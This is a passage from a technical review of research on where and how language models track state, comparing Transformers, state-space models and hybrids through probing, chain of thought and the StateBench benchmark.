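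Information is most readable at a greater fraction of the model's depth in Mamba than in Pythia on both tasks, as it was for bracket depth in Jiang's pretrained models. But Mamba-2, which is also a state-space model, peaks earlier than Pythia on both, so state-space models do not always encode information later. Accuracy differs more consistently, especially for answers in the middle of the text. On the pairs task, average accuracy for those answers was 40.7% for state-space models, 88.2% for Transformers and 98.2% for hybrids.

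In all 21 models and on both tasks, the location was most readable before the last layer. This differs from Parity, probably because the model uses the location to fetch the answer but never has to output it.

Hoang and colleagues also measured how varied the hidden states of different tokens are at each layer. Their measure, effective rank, is

exp(−Σ p_k log p_k),

where p_k is the k-th singular value of the matrix of hidden states, divided by the sum of all of them. It counts roughly how many directions the tokens use. On average, Transformers kept 87.3% of their peak diversity at the last layer and state-space models 55.2%. After the researchers replaced the main weights with random ones, state-space models ended with more diversity than Transformers, so the loss comes from training and is not built into recurrence.

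However, diversity is a poor indicator of whether a probe can find the answer. On the pairs task, the hybrid kept 11.7% of its peak diversity and Mamba-2 kept 10.0%, yet the answer was far more readable from the hybrid's last layer.

Experiments on hybrid models suggest that attention layers and recurrent layers do different jobs. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) had a model read a text, then kept either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent layers' memory and reset the other. It concluded that the model cannot look up particular items in the recurrent memory. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers use to look items up. If so, the layer where a retrieved fact becomes readable in a hybrid depends partly on where its designers placed the attention layers.

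These tasks involve finding a fixed item rather than updating a state. They provide evidence about the architectures' access to earlier text, but not about whether a hybrid would handle permutations in different layers from a Transformer.

### Writing the state down

Language models can also write intermediate results before they answer, which is called chain of thought. For a group product, the model reads the elements m₁ to m_n and then writes the running products q₁, q₂ and so on. To produce q_i, it only has to multiply q_(i−1), which it has already written, by m_i. The number of layers therefore no longer has to grow with the length of the string.

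Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tested Transformers on the three 60-element groups that Merrill and colleagues had used, including A5. A one-layer Transformer learned all three on sequences up to length 100 when it wrote out the states, but not without writing them out. It also failed on longer sequences when given blank "pause" tokens instead. The extra tokens help because they contain the state, not only because they allow more computation.

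Zhang and colleagues used patching to find where a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on A5 computes the next state. The results suggested that this happens mainly in the MLPs, the small networks that follow attention, especially the first layer's MLP at the current element and the last few layers' MLPs at the end of the text. The last layer's MLP contributed on average 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

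The share of these networks' neurons that corresponded to particular states rose from 38.7% in the third-to-last layer to 79.6% in the second-to-last and 90.0% in the last. For two prompts that activate the sets of neurons A and B, Zhang and colleagues computed the overlap |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which should be 1 if the prompts lead to the same state and 0 if they lead to different ones. The model's overlap was within 0.01 of these values on average. They describe this as a finite-state automaton inside the network, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

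One layer is enough for this computation, so its late location doesn't mean that it needs 12. Training seems to have placed the final lookup close to the output, similar to how small networks trained on Parity often solved it only in their last layer.

The model relies heavily on the last state it wrote, q_(i−1). A false q_(i−1) reduced accuracy to 1.7%, chance level for 60 states, while a false state earlier in the list hardly mattered. Training on strings with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the model learned to recover the true previous state from its own hidden states.

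When the training examples left out some steps, probes at one position could read the next three states. The network had learned to make up to three updates in a single pass. A model that writes out fewer states has to do more of the computation in its layers.

A model that writes out its steps can still fail on strings longer than those it was trained on. One model trained on strings of up to 20 elements was right on 98% of strings with 21 elements, 53% with 23 and none with 30, while an LSTM was right at all three lengths every time. Each written step still requires the model to find the matching element in the input.

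In Dai and Fan's tests, written reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow longer series of swaps, with a median improvement of 4.6 times. It hardly changed how many identical items the models could count, with a median of 1.07 times. This may be because a swap in a story names its objects, so the model can match a note to the sentence it came from, whereas identical items have nothing to tell them apart.

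### The same updates in different words

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* comes closest to separating the update rule from the wording. Its benchmark, StateBench, derives all four difficulty levels from the same sequences, so the number of variables and the positions of the assignments match across levels. It presents each sequence in six formats, including program code and instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

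Two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, the Transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid version, were about 90% accurate on overwriting in their best format, but did no better than chance on sequences with swaps at any length. Much smaller hybrids trained directly on the swap sequences learned them at the training lengths, so the pretrained hybrid's failure comes at least partly from its training rather than from a limit of the architecture.

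Wording mattered a lot even when the updates were identical. Some small models were nearly perfect on write-once sequences worded like a familiar long-text benchmark, but close to chance when the same sequences were worded as spreadsheet instructions. The strongest commercial models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

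The benchmark scores only answers. Probing each layer on the benchmark's matched sequences would show whether swaps become readable at later layers than overwrites when length and wording stay the same. Neither the box passages nor the family stories can show this.
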